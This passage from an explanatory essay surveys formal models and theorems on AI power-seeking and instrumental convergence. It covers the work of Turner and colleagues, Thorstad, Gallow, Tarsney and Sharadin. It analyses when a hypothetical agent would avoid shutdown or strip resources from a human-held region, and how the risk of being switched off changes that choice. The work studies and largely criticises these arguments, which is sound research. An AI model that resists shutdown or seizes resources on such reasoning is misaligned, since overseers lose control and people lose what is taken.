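|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.5 or more |
| Collecting the energy from H uses up half of it | 2 | 3 | 0.25 or more |
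| Burning a bit of H also ruins a 0 in A | 2 | 2 | anything above 0 |
| A third region holds 100 bits that the agent doesn't value | 4 | 4 | anything above 0 |
| The same third region, but A starts with 1,000 0s | 550 | 552 | 0.5 or more |

With a third region to burn, the agent can flip all four 0s in A without touching H. Burning H then gains it nothing, so even the slightest concern for H is enough to make the agent spare it. An agent wholly indifferent to H has no reason either to burn it or to spare it. When A holds 1,000 0s, the third region supplies 25 times as much energy as H could, but the agent can still use more, so the threshold returns to 0.5. Tipler's argument therefore also needs the premise that the agent can fully achieve its goal before the resources run out.

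In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) find the same pattern in a model of people. A stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources, but each agent can consume only a limited amount. The strongest therefore takes its favourite bundle, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Without the limit, the strongest would get everything. If there are as many houses as agents and each agent can use only one, the weakest gets whichever house is left. Piccione and Rubinstein defend the limit as realistic for physical consumption, but agree that it is not plausible for the desire for wealth.

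The model also makes seizing resources easier than it might be in practice. The agent can act in every region at once and has no deadline. An agent that had a deadline and could work in only one region at a time might spend all its time on the richest region and never reach H. People in H also don't fight back unless the designer writes their response into the rules for what happens there. If taking resources from H carried more than a 50% risk that people would switch the agent off before it had flipped anything, even an indifferent agent would do better to leave H alone.

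The agent's actions in A also have no side effects in H, because regions affect each other only through the agent's resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no such boundaries. Links between regions can protect people, as when burning H would ruin part of A, but they can also harm people from whom the agent takes nothing, as when smoke from A drifts into H.

The agent also always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this intractable in any realistic environment, and say their model can't show when an agent with limited reasoning would start stripping regions. An agent that settles for a good enough plan isn't necessarily safer. If the agent in the two-region example accepted any plan that scored at least 2, it might leave H alone or burn it, since both would qualify. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that such an agent could reach its target by building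 a second agent that maximises the score.

Finally, the agent in the model is outside the universe it acts on, so its computer occupies no region and its planning uses no energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest some makeshift ways to represent computing power, such as letting an agent act more often once it holds certain resources, but they would prefer a model in which the agent is part of its environment.

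## Theorems on power-seeking in Markov decision processes

The region model shows what an agent does with one fixed utility function, but instrumental convergence is a claim about many different goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) therefore hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function, asking how many reward functions make each action the best choice. They prove that under certain conditions, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. An option is any future the agent can bring about, whether or not it involves money or machines. The paper's claim about resources is only a conjecture.

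### Options as ways of spending time

Suppose the report agent has finished its report and must choose between two publishing services. Service A offers one format and Service B offers nine. The agent can't change services after signing up or change the format after publishing. Each service is a state the agent passes through, and each of the ten formats is a permanent outcome, a state the agent never leaves.

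A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its *visit distribution*, which lists how often the agent visits each state under that policy. The discount factor, *γ*, gives later visits less weight, just as it does later rewards. If the agent is at Service B and publishes in the third format, its one visit to Service B counts as 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its endless stay in the third format counts as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, or 9 in total. Its total discounted reward is therefore the reward for being at Service B plus nine times the reward for the third format.

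The same method works for any policy, multiplying the discounted visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results. The total for the best policy from state *s* is the optimal value, *V\*(s, γ)*.

The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can choose from that state. It has one at Service A and nine at Service B. Turner and colleagues set aside any option that could never be the single best choice. For example, if the agent could switch between two formats at every step, alternating would never be strictly better than staying with the better format.

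### The POWER formula

To measure power, Turner and colleagues average the optimal value over a range of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here *R(s)* is the reward in the agent's current state, and *E* is the average over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions. The optimal value measures how well the agent can do at one goal, so its average measures how well the agent can do across a range of goals. Subtracting *R(s)* removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect.

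Without the factor at the front, the measure would usually grow without limit as the discount factor approached 1. This is because the agent's future visits have a total weight of *γ*/(1 − *γ*), which is 9 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. The factor at the front makes POWER an average reward per step, weighted towards the near future.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At Service A, the agent can publish in only one format. If that format has reward *r*, the optimal value is *R(s)* plus *rγ*/(1 − *γ*), and the formula reduces this to *r*. The average of *r* is 1/2, so Service A has a POWER of 1/2.

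At a service with *n* formats, the agent picks the one with the highest reward, so POWER is the average of the largest of *n* draws. The largest draw is below *x* only if all *n* draws are, which has probability *xⁿ*. The average is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

This gives 2/3 for two formats and 0.9 for nine. Adding another nine formats would raise POWER only to about 0.947, because the best of nine random rewards is already close to the maximum.

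POWER depends on how much time the agent can spend in each state, as well as on how many states it can reach. If the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, which it has to leave after one step, its POWER approaches 7/12 (about 0.58) as the discount factor approaches 1. This is more than the 1/2 for one permanent outcome but less than the 2/3 for two, because the agent can spend at most half its time in the second state. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because measuring empowerment requires choosing an arbitrary number of steps to look ahead.

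POWER also depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If the distribution includes only a reward function that rewards shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that an agent that regarded shutdown as best could therefore seek power by shutting itself down. With just one goal, POWER measures how well the agent can achieve that goal, which is much narrower than an ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

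The formula also assumes that the agent knows its best policy. Some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but this doesn't mean you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the policies the agent knows. In an environment with five permanent outcomes and random rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it can find three outcomes and 5/6 once it can find all five, so it becomes more powerful by learning, even if its resources stay the same.

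### What "most" means

Developers don't choose an AI system's rewards at random, so Turner and colleagues also need results that hold for other reward functions. They start from any reward function and permute it, which means keeping the same list of rewards but changing which states get them. For example, if one state has a reward of 5 and another has 2, a permutation might swap the two. They call the set of all permutations of a reward function its *orbit*.

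In their terminology, Service B has at least as much POWER as Service A for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations give B strictly more POWER as give A strictly more. Ties don't count, so "most" can mean exactly half of the remaining permutations. If a reward function gives every state the same reward, all its permutations are ties.

The majority is often much larger than half. If an agent is so patient that only the permanent outcome matters to it, its better choice is the service that offers the format with the highest reward. Ten different rewards can be assigned to the ten formats in 10! ways, and 9! of these give the highest reward to Service A's only format. Service A is therefore the better choice in a tenth of the permutations and Service B in the other nine-tenths. Similarly, if the rewards are random and independent, the probability that a branch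 with *n* outcomes is optimal against a branch with one approaches *n*/(*n* + 1) as the discount factor approaches 1.

This probability equals Service B's POWER, but the two measure different things. If Service A also had nine formats, Service B would be the better choice only half the time, while its POWER would still be 0.9.

The count gives every permutation equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

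### The theorems and their conditions

The theorems compare sets of options based on whether one contains a copy of another. Service B contains a copy of Service A's options because everything the agent could do at A becomes something it could do at B if we swap the labels of the two services and swap the label of A's format with that of one of B's formats. A copy has to match the original in timing and probabilities as well as in the number of options.

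Turner and colleagues first prove that if state B contains a copy of state A's options, B has at least as much POWER as A for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. They pair reward functions by swapping the rewards of matched states, which gives B more POWER whenever A had more. Each permutation of the rewards that favours A therefore has a partner that favours B, so those that favour A cannot outnumber those that favour B. If B also has an option outside the copy that could be the single best choice, then it is false that A has at least as much POWER as B for most reward functions.

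A second theorem compares two actions, where the options that follow the first contain a copy of those that follow the second. The first action tends to lead to more POWER if the agent can't return to its current state after taking the second action. It also tends to be optimal if the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them, or an equivalent action, now. Both conclusions hold for every discount factor. The choice between the two publishing services meets both conditions.

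Exact copies are rare in realistic environments. The third theorem avoids part of this problem by considering an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. All that matters for this agent is which long-run pattern it settles into, such as staying in one state or circling among several. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares any states with the remaining patterns worth choosing, the agent tends to end up in the larger set.

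The agent therefore tends not to settle permanently in any particular state if there are at least two others where it could stay. This matters most for shutdown, which designers often represent as a single state that the agent can't leave. In an example Turner and colleagues take from the video game *Pac-Man*, the game ends if the player moves towards a nearby ghost, but the player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns by moving away. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual scoring.

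The third theorem covers only where an agent ends up, not its route there, and an action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. Suppose three rooms stand in a row, connected by one-way doors. The agent can enter either the first or the second room, and can stay in any room for good. If the agent is very patient and rewards are random, the first room has a POWER of 3/4, because all three rooms are available from there, and the second has a POWER of 2/3. But entering the first room is optimal only if it has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent does better by going straight to the second room. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same values to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER.

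### How patience changes the result

An impatient agent benefits less from having many options, because it gives little weight to the rewards it receives after choosing. With independent uniform rewards, Service B's POWER is 0.9 for every discount factor, but the probability that Service B is the better service depends on how patient the agent is.

| Discount factor | Chance that Service B is the better choice |
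|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 89.6% |
| Close to 1 | 90% |

With a discount factor close to 0, the agent considers only the reward for being at the service itself, and the two services are equally likely to have the higher reward. The theorem about actions still holds, but only because its definition of "most" includes half.

Delays make patience more important. Suppose Service A can publish at once in a format worth 0.8 per step, while Service B's best format is worth 0.9 but takes three steps longer, during which the agent gets no reward. Waiting is worthwhile only if 0.9*γ*³ exceeds 0.8, which requires a discount factor above about 0.96. The delay also means that Service B no longer contains a copy of Service A's options, because the timing differs. The first two theorems therefore don't apply, although the one about average reward still does. Resources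 usually take time to gather, so this is often the relevant case for an agent deciding whether to acquire them.

### From options to resources

Turner and colleagues discuss resources only after proving their theorems. They conjecture that when the discount factor is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this conjecture. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

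The theorems support the conjecture only if extra resources give the agent more options. Suppose the report agent can bring about two permanent outcomes with one machine-hour and nine with ten machine-hours. Under random rewards, the extra hours raise its POWER from 2/3 to 9/10. If it could still reach only the same two outcomes with ten hours, its POWER would stay at 2/3.

The agent also has to keep its old options on the same schedule. If maintaining its machines takes time, it might reach its original outcomes later. The larger holding would then no longer contain a copy of the smaller one's options, and the theorems that apply to every discount factor would not cover it. This requirement is similar to the free disposal that the budget argument requires.

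Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose trying to get the extra hours might lead the owner to shut the agent down. Reaching an outcome with 80% probability isn't a copy of reaching it for certain, so the theorems no longer determine which choice most reward functions favour, but one can still calculate the expected POWER of trying. Shutdown is one permanent outcome, so its POWER is 1/2 under random rewards. If the chance of shutdown is *p*, the expected POWER of trying is 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.5*p*, which exceeds 2/3 as long as *p* is below about 58%. The agent can seek POWER despite a high risk of shutdown because a random reward function values shutdown as much, on average, as any other state. An agent that got no reward after shutdown would have more reason to be cautious.

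Resources that the agent can easily get later add little POWER now. Turner and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move between two states in either direction, in one step and with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − *γ*, which is 0.01 when the discount factor *γ* is 0.99. If the report agent can rent and return machines at will, it has almost as much POWER without them as with them. Acquiring machines now makes a large difference to its POWER only if acquiring them later might be impossible, slow or uncertain.

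The reward function also has to distinguish between the new outcomes, because an agent that is indifferent between all nine formats gains nothing from being able to choose among them.

Even if all these conditions hold, other people lose something only if the resource is rival, meaning others can't use it while the agent holds it, or if the agent uses it in a way that affects them. Turner and colleagues' model has no other agents, so it doesn't cover either possibility. Keeping options open can even protect the surroundings. In a room with a vase, for example, most reward functions would discourage an agent from breaking the vase immediately, because doing so would permanently reduce the agent's options.

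### Goals about states and goals about actions

In the theorems, rewards depend on the state of the environment. Turner later extended the argument beyond Markov decision processes and found that its strength depends heavily on what the goals are about.

Suppose an agent first chooses whether to shut down. If it stays on, it sets a lamp to red or green at each of the next ten steps, and the lamp then keeps its last colour forever. If it shuts down, the lamp stays dark and the agent's commands have no effect. The table shows how often staying on is optimal when a goal gives a different score to each possibility it distinguishes and every permutation of those scores has equal weight. For goals about states, the results are for a very patient agent.

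| What the goal scores | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after staying on | Permutations that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permanent state | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| The whole sequence of observations | 1 | 1,024 | 99.9% |
| The whole sequence of actions and observations | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

If the goal depends only on what the agent observes, ten choices between two colours give 1,024 possible sequences, whereas after shutdown the agent observes only darkness. But if the goal also distinguishes between actions, the commands that the agent sends after shutdown count too, even though they do nothing, so there are as many possible histories after shutdown as after staying on. Swapping the two sets of histories pairs each goal that favours shutdown with one that favours staying on, so neither choice is favoured by most goals. An optimal agent with a random goal of this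 kind would appear to act at random.

This shows that the theorems depend on goals being about how the world turns out. It doesn't show that agents with goals about their own histories are safe, because an agent whose goal gives a high score to every history that ends with a green lamp would still have a reason to stay on. Many of the tasks that people give AI agents are about outcomes. The consultancy owner wants a report, and probably doesn't care which sequence of commands produces it. But a rule such as "never delete a record" is about the agent's actions, and counting permutations gives no general prediction for agents whose goals consist entirely of such rules.

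### Dreamland

Even when goals are about states, the result depends on how many states the model contains. Thorstad shows this by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step but can never leave Dreamland. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options available elsewhere, so by the theorems an agent will tend to prefer entering it. Suppose a very patient agent with independent random rewards can choose among nine permanent outcomes in the outside world. If the only alternative is a single shutdown state, it prefers the outside world with a probability of 90%. If the alternative is 90 states in Dreamland, it prefers Dreamland with a probability of 90/99, or about 91%. Adding harmless states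 therefore reverses the prediction, although the outside world is unchanged.

Thorstad argues that neither of the obvious replies helps Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then teaching agents about Dreamland is a simple way to make them harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they can no longer infer much from the number of states. The same agent might also see the outcomes outside Dreamland as fairly similar.

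The second reply seems more plausible. If all 90 states in Dreamland always have the same reward, they count as one outcome, and the probability that the agent prefers the outside world returns to 90%. A defender of the theorems could argue that this is the right way to count, because people train AI systems to produce things like reports and chess wins, not particular internal processes. But this argument relies on a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and counting permutations was supposed to make such claims unnecessary.

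A defender could also object that Dreamland would in practice have to run on computers, which need electricity and which people could switch off. An agent that wanted to count sheep forever might therefore try to secure its electricity supply. Thorstad's example rules this out by making Dreamland permanent, just as many of Turner and colleagues' examples make shutdown permanent.

### Permuted goals and actual goals

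Thorstad also objects that permuting an agent's goals reveals little about what it will do, because the agent pursues its own goals, not the permutations. Even an agent that is uncertain about its rewards already accounts for that uncertainty when it chooses an action. The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for example because its designers made a small mistake. Thorstad notes that showing this requires an argument about designers and training, which the theorems don't provide.

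The number of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't show how likely training is to produce one of them. Thorstad illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, 18 make a crime the best choice. This doesn't mean that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, since his upbringing and his capacity for moral learning made some assignments far more likely than others.

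Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking "in the absence of prior information". They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find permutations that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems help to show what a designer has to get right. For example, in an environment with many permanent outcomes, a very patient agent will accept shutdown only if no other available outcome has a higher reward. The theorems don't show how often designers would fail to arrange this.

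For some goals, we can see that an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown without considering permutations of its reward function. An agent rewarded only for winning at chess gets no reward after shutdown, so it has a reason to stay on if this gives it a chance of winning. It may not act on that reason, as Thorstad emphasises by distinguishing what is useful to agents from what they pursue.

Turner has since become more cautious about applying the theorems to real AI systems. According to a footnote in a later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, the paper assumes that a reward function is a reasonable description of a trained agent's goals. This is sometimes roughly true, as when a chess agent is rewarded only for winning, and sometimes false. Training uses rewards to change how a system behaves, but the system doesn't necessarily come to value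 the rewards. Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* criticises other counting arguments in AI safety and warns that some policy proposals seem to rest on unsound arguments.

Turner also came to regard his focus on optimal policies as a mistake. The original paper already cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that real agents often can't observe the full state of their environment, so the theorems don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. Finding an optimal policy for anything like the real world would take an impossible amount of computation. The best reply is that an agent doesn't need an optimal policy to recognise a bad option. Even a mediocre chess player can see that resigning won't win the game. Later theorems extend the results to some agents that don't optimise perfectly, and to trained agents under further assumptions.

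## Whether randomly chosen goals favour resources

If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, whether we should expect it to gather resources depends a lot on how we model that ignorance. Turner and colleagues studied the question using rewards for states. Gallow uses decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, and concludes that we mostly should not expect it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that random goals favour power, but doubts that it predicts much in ordinary situations.

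### Gallow's random agent

Gallow gives every possible world a score for how well it would satisfy the agent. A world here is a whole history, so two worlds with the same result can differ in how the agent achieved it. He treats the scores as random and makes three assumptions about them. Every world has the same expected score. Each score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it. The scores are also independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest.

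Under these conditions, an agent with two possible actions is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. Any goal's scores can be reflected about the average, so that a world 3 points above the average moves to 3 points below. The reflected goal is as probable as the original and reverses the agent's preference between the two actions. If the agent can only rent a hundred computers or leave them alone, it is therefore no more likely to prefer renting them.

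With more than two actions, or with choices still to come, Gallow does find some biases. The first favours actions that leave less to chance. If an action has many possible results, high and low scores tend to cancel out in its expected utility, so it is rarely the best or the worst available. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is

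$$\sigma\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots}$$

where the *p*s are the probabilities of its possible results. This is *σ* for an action with a certain result, about 0.71*σ* for one with two equally likely results and 0.5*σ* for one with four. An agent choosing among these three actions would pick them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%, provided no two of them could lead to the same world. The bias is modest, and Gallow proves that it has a limit. In a choice among *n* actions of this kind, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25% for three actions.

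The second bias is towards keeping present goals. Suppose the agent can either keep its goals and later choose between two prizes, or change its goals so that it will choose the first prize. Keeping its goals gives it the better of two worlds by its present standards, while changing them gives it only one. If the scores of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its goals is the better choice two-thirds of the time. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the principle that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that when an agent abandons a goal, it does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

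The third bias favours actions that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes, the agent has to take one, and its scores for them are drawn independently from the same distribution, it waits on the first day 90% of the time. A very patient agent usually preferred the publishing service with nine formats for the same reason.

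### Why more choices need not mean more resources

Gallow argues that the third bias, towards actions that allow more choices later, is not a bias towards resources. Money and computers do allow more choices later, but an action can lead to many possible choices without making any of them secure. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of being destroyed. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With up to nine rounds, there are ten possible plans and nine of them begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably start by risking its existence.

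The bias against chance doesn't clearly favour resources either. An agent that enhances its own intelligence may not know what it will choose afterwards, and the survival of a disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict. Removing rivals could reduce the number of choices ahead, because agents force decisions on one another. Larger menus of options take longer to consider and can provoke resentment in agents with fewer options. Some goals also leave no time for preparation. If an agent wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the delivery.

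Gallow adds that a bias towards an action doesn't make the action likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

These arguments show that the three biases don't automatically favour gathering resources, but resources may still have an advantage in the decisions real agents face. Gallow assigns probabilities to goals but knows of no natural way to assign them to decisions, so we can't use his model to estimate how often an agent will have a worthwhile opportunity to gather resources.

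### An early action that multiplies later ones

Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* on the Alignment Forum in 2023. One commenter objected that the draft's models included nothing like acquiring resources or improving technology. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers, which an agent could edit over a million steps. The agent could make small edits throughout, or spend the first step on better technology and then make larger edits. The commenter argued that most random goals would favour getting the technology first.

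Gallow replied that he had proved that, for any two complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. One bias favours plans that begin by seeking power, because there are more of them, but another works against them, because they are less predictable. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example.

The commenter answered that the test should be how often the *best* plan begins with better technology, not how pairs of plans compare. The best plan could nearly always begin that way even if, for any two particular plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. In Gallow's prize example, an agent is equally likely to prefer the first prize or the seventh, but the best plan usually begins with waiting. The commenter also suggested making the world predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same, so that neither of Gallow's biases would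 apply.

A smaller version of the example shows what the answer depends on. A number starts at 0. The agent first either fetches a tool or does nothing, and then makes nine edits. Each edit raises or lowers the number by 1 without the tool, or by 100 with it. Either way, there are 512 possible sequences of edits and ten possible final numbers.

| What the goal scores | Chance that fetching the tool is best |
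|---|---|
| Each complete sequence, independently | 50% |
| Each final number, independently | 50% |
| Closeness to a random target between −1,000 and 1,000 | about 95% |
| Closeness to a random target between −9 and 9 | 0% |

If scores are independent, the tool has no advantage, because it gives the agent different final numbers to choose from but no more of them. It becomes valuable when similar results have similar scores, because the agent can then benefit from using it to get closer to a distant target. Other commenters on the draft objected to Gallow's independence condition for this reason. They expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly, as the consultancy owner would value a report on 990 accidents almost as much as one on 1,000.

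The commenter was therefore right that Gallow's result for pairs of plans doesn't settle the matter, but the advantage of better technology comes from an added assumption about goals. The last row shows that this assumption isn't enough by itself, since the tool makes every edit too large and so hinders an agent whose target is already within reach.

### Tarsney's larger sets of lotteries

Tarsney describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can choose from. A lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of a printed report and a 50% chance of an online one. A more powerful position offers a wider range of lotteries.

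His conditions on random goals are looser than Gallow's and don't require the utilities to be independent. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave a goal equally probable, every region of possible utilities must have positive probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. But the swapping condition treats all outcomes alike, so it gives no special weight to goals in which neighbouring numbers have similar scores.

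Tarsney's simplest measure of power is *inclusion*. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more. His Proposition 1 states that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the larger position. Suppose the report agent can publish in format A or B, and a new position would let it choose A, B or C. If there are no ties among the formats, an agent with random goals has a one-third chance of liking C best and therefore strictly preferring the new position. Otherwise it is indifferent and picks either position with equal probability, so its overall chance of choosing the larger position is two-thirds.

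The second measure, *interiority*, requires that from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent can shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and still have a lottery in the larger set. Proposition 2 states that an agent with random goals then chooses the position with the larger set with probability 1. Because the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, it can take the best lottery in the smaller set and shift some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, which gives it a lottery in the larger set that it prefers.

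For example, suppose the report agent can give any one of the three formats a 50% chance and each of the others 25%. With more money, it could give its chosen format 80% and the others 10% each. If it values the formats at 1, 0.5 and 0, the extra money raises its expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85. It would accept up to about a 26% risk of getting the worst format in return for a chance at the larger budget. An agent with other preferences would accept a different risk, but any agent that prefers some formats to others would accept some risk.

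Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power increase an agent's power in this second sense if they help with any goal it might have. He calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than the corresponding arguments for survival and information, because it requires much idealisation. A larger budget might help with a printed report but not with an online one. It might also take a day to obtain, which would rule out every outcome that depends on finishing today. And if the agent can already guarantee one of the outcomes, interiority fails, because more money cannot raise that outcome's probability above 100%.

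Survival and information fit the scheme more easily. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and it could presumably have had that same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. An agent that receives free information can always ignore it.

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. An ability with no drawbacks can never make an agent worse off, but neither can birthday candles with no drawbacks. Tarsney grants that his first two propositions are mathematically elementary, but replies that they still show when an agent would run risks to gain power, and that they unite several more specific claims about useful means. He also accepts that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank one choice above another.

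Turner and colleagues rank more choices by allowing outcomes to swap labels, but this weakens the result. For example, one position might offer a single lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while another offers a choice of two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap A and B, the first position's lottery becomes one of the second's two. But C has the same chance in every lottery, so an agent chooses the first position if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A. The extra lottery therefore doesn't make an agent with random goals more likely to choose the second position.

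### Why no ranking of power is complete

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions by which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. An example with three outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each.

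| Agent | Utilities of the outcomes | Eliminate one | Raise one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with two outcomes | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 4/5 |
| Content with one outcome | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The agent that is content with two outcomes mainly wants to avoid the third, so it prefers the first position, while the agent that is content with only one wants to make that outcome as likely as possible, so it prefers the second. Both kinds of goal can treat the three outcomes evenly, with each outcome equally likely to be the one the agent avoids or seeks. If random goals are mostly of the first kind, agents will usually prefer the first position, and if they are mostly of the second kind, agents will usually prefer the second. Ranking one position above the other therefore gives the wrong prediction in one of these cases, and ranking them equally is wrong in both.

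More generally, if the middle outcome has utility *x* on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1, eliminating the worst outcome gives an expected utility of (1 + *x*)/2, and making the best more likely gives (3 + *x*)/5. Eliminating the worst is better when *x* is above 1/3. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two-thirds of agents prefer to eliminate the worst outcome. But a different distribution could reverse the majority.

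Comparing resources raises the same difficulty. The report agent might spend 100 dollars on backups, which protect it against one bad outcome, or on faster computers, which improve its chance of an excellent report. Which purchase gives it more useful power depends on how good a report must be to satisfy it.

*Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. It offers every possible lottery, so no agent can do better in another position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Suppose an agent can give any one of the three outcomes a 99% chance and each of the others 0.5%. The agent that is content with only one outcome expects a utility of 0.99, compared with 0.6 in the better of its earlier positions. The agent that is content with two expects 0.995, only slightly less than the 1 it could have had.

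How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it expects without it. If it expects 0.5, it would accept almost an even chance of the worst outcome to get that power. If it already expects 0.98, it would accept only about a 2% risk. Tarsney therefore thinks his results apply more to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than to agents in a world where many others can resist them. In such a world, seeking power is usually risky and closes off options such as a quiet life. An agent with 500 dollars and ten rented computers is in that kind of world.

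### What it means to promote a goal

The claim that resources promote almost any goal also depends on the baseline they are compared with. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* begins with the idea that an action promotes a goal if it raises the probability of achieving it. Measuring that rise against doing nothing, which might seem the natural baseline, gives odd results. Suppose a job applicant will be hired if and only if they do nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes their goal, but by this measure it doesn't, because it cannot give them a better chance than doing nothing.

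Sharadin's solution is to compare actions directly. Taking one action *rather than* another promotes a goal if the first makes success more likely than the second would. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but few agents face only those two options. It would be more worrying if acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts also promoted almost any goal, but for many goals it doesn't. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

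Bostrom's example of the agent that keeps checking its paperclips suggests, in reply, that extra resources may slightly increase the chance of success even for a modest goal. An open-ended goal, such as calculating the digits of π, could use any amount. Sharadin answers that *having* more resources may help even when *pursuing* them doesn't. Pursuing an extreme amount is usually harder than pursuing a moderate amount and can fail in more damaging ways. Even an agent with an open-ended goal may therefore do better by seeking fewer resources.

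This answer is weaker for very capable agents, if they can acquire resources quickly and with little risk. Gallow objects that calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's goals, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. But greater skill can reduce the chance of failure whatever the agent wants. Sharadin's argument is strongest for agents that already have enough for their tasks and would have to take risks to get more. He notes that if every agent had a basic income, none would have to choose between extreme resources and no resources. The report agent's owner does something similar by giving it 500 dollars at the start.

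Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. Counting another grain of sand promotes the goal of counting every grain on a beach, but becoming richer doesn't. This account gives even less support to the claim that agents have a general reason to acquire resources. It also implies that most preparation doesn't promote a goal, however useful it is. Defenders of the account usually combine it with one based on probability.

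### From useful to pursued

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate when they argue about instrumental convergence. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The third is that they are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

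The argument that a larger budget never hurts supports the first claim, as do Tarsney's propositions in their idealised setting. The second claim also depends on what the agent would give up to get resources and on its other goals. Gallow says being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

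The third claim requires much more. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank for money, and fewer still seek control over humanity. Thorstad argues that an agent would have to care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it would accept catastrophe to achieve its goals. Tarsney replies to worries about exact probabilities that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be alarming. He adds that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it.

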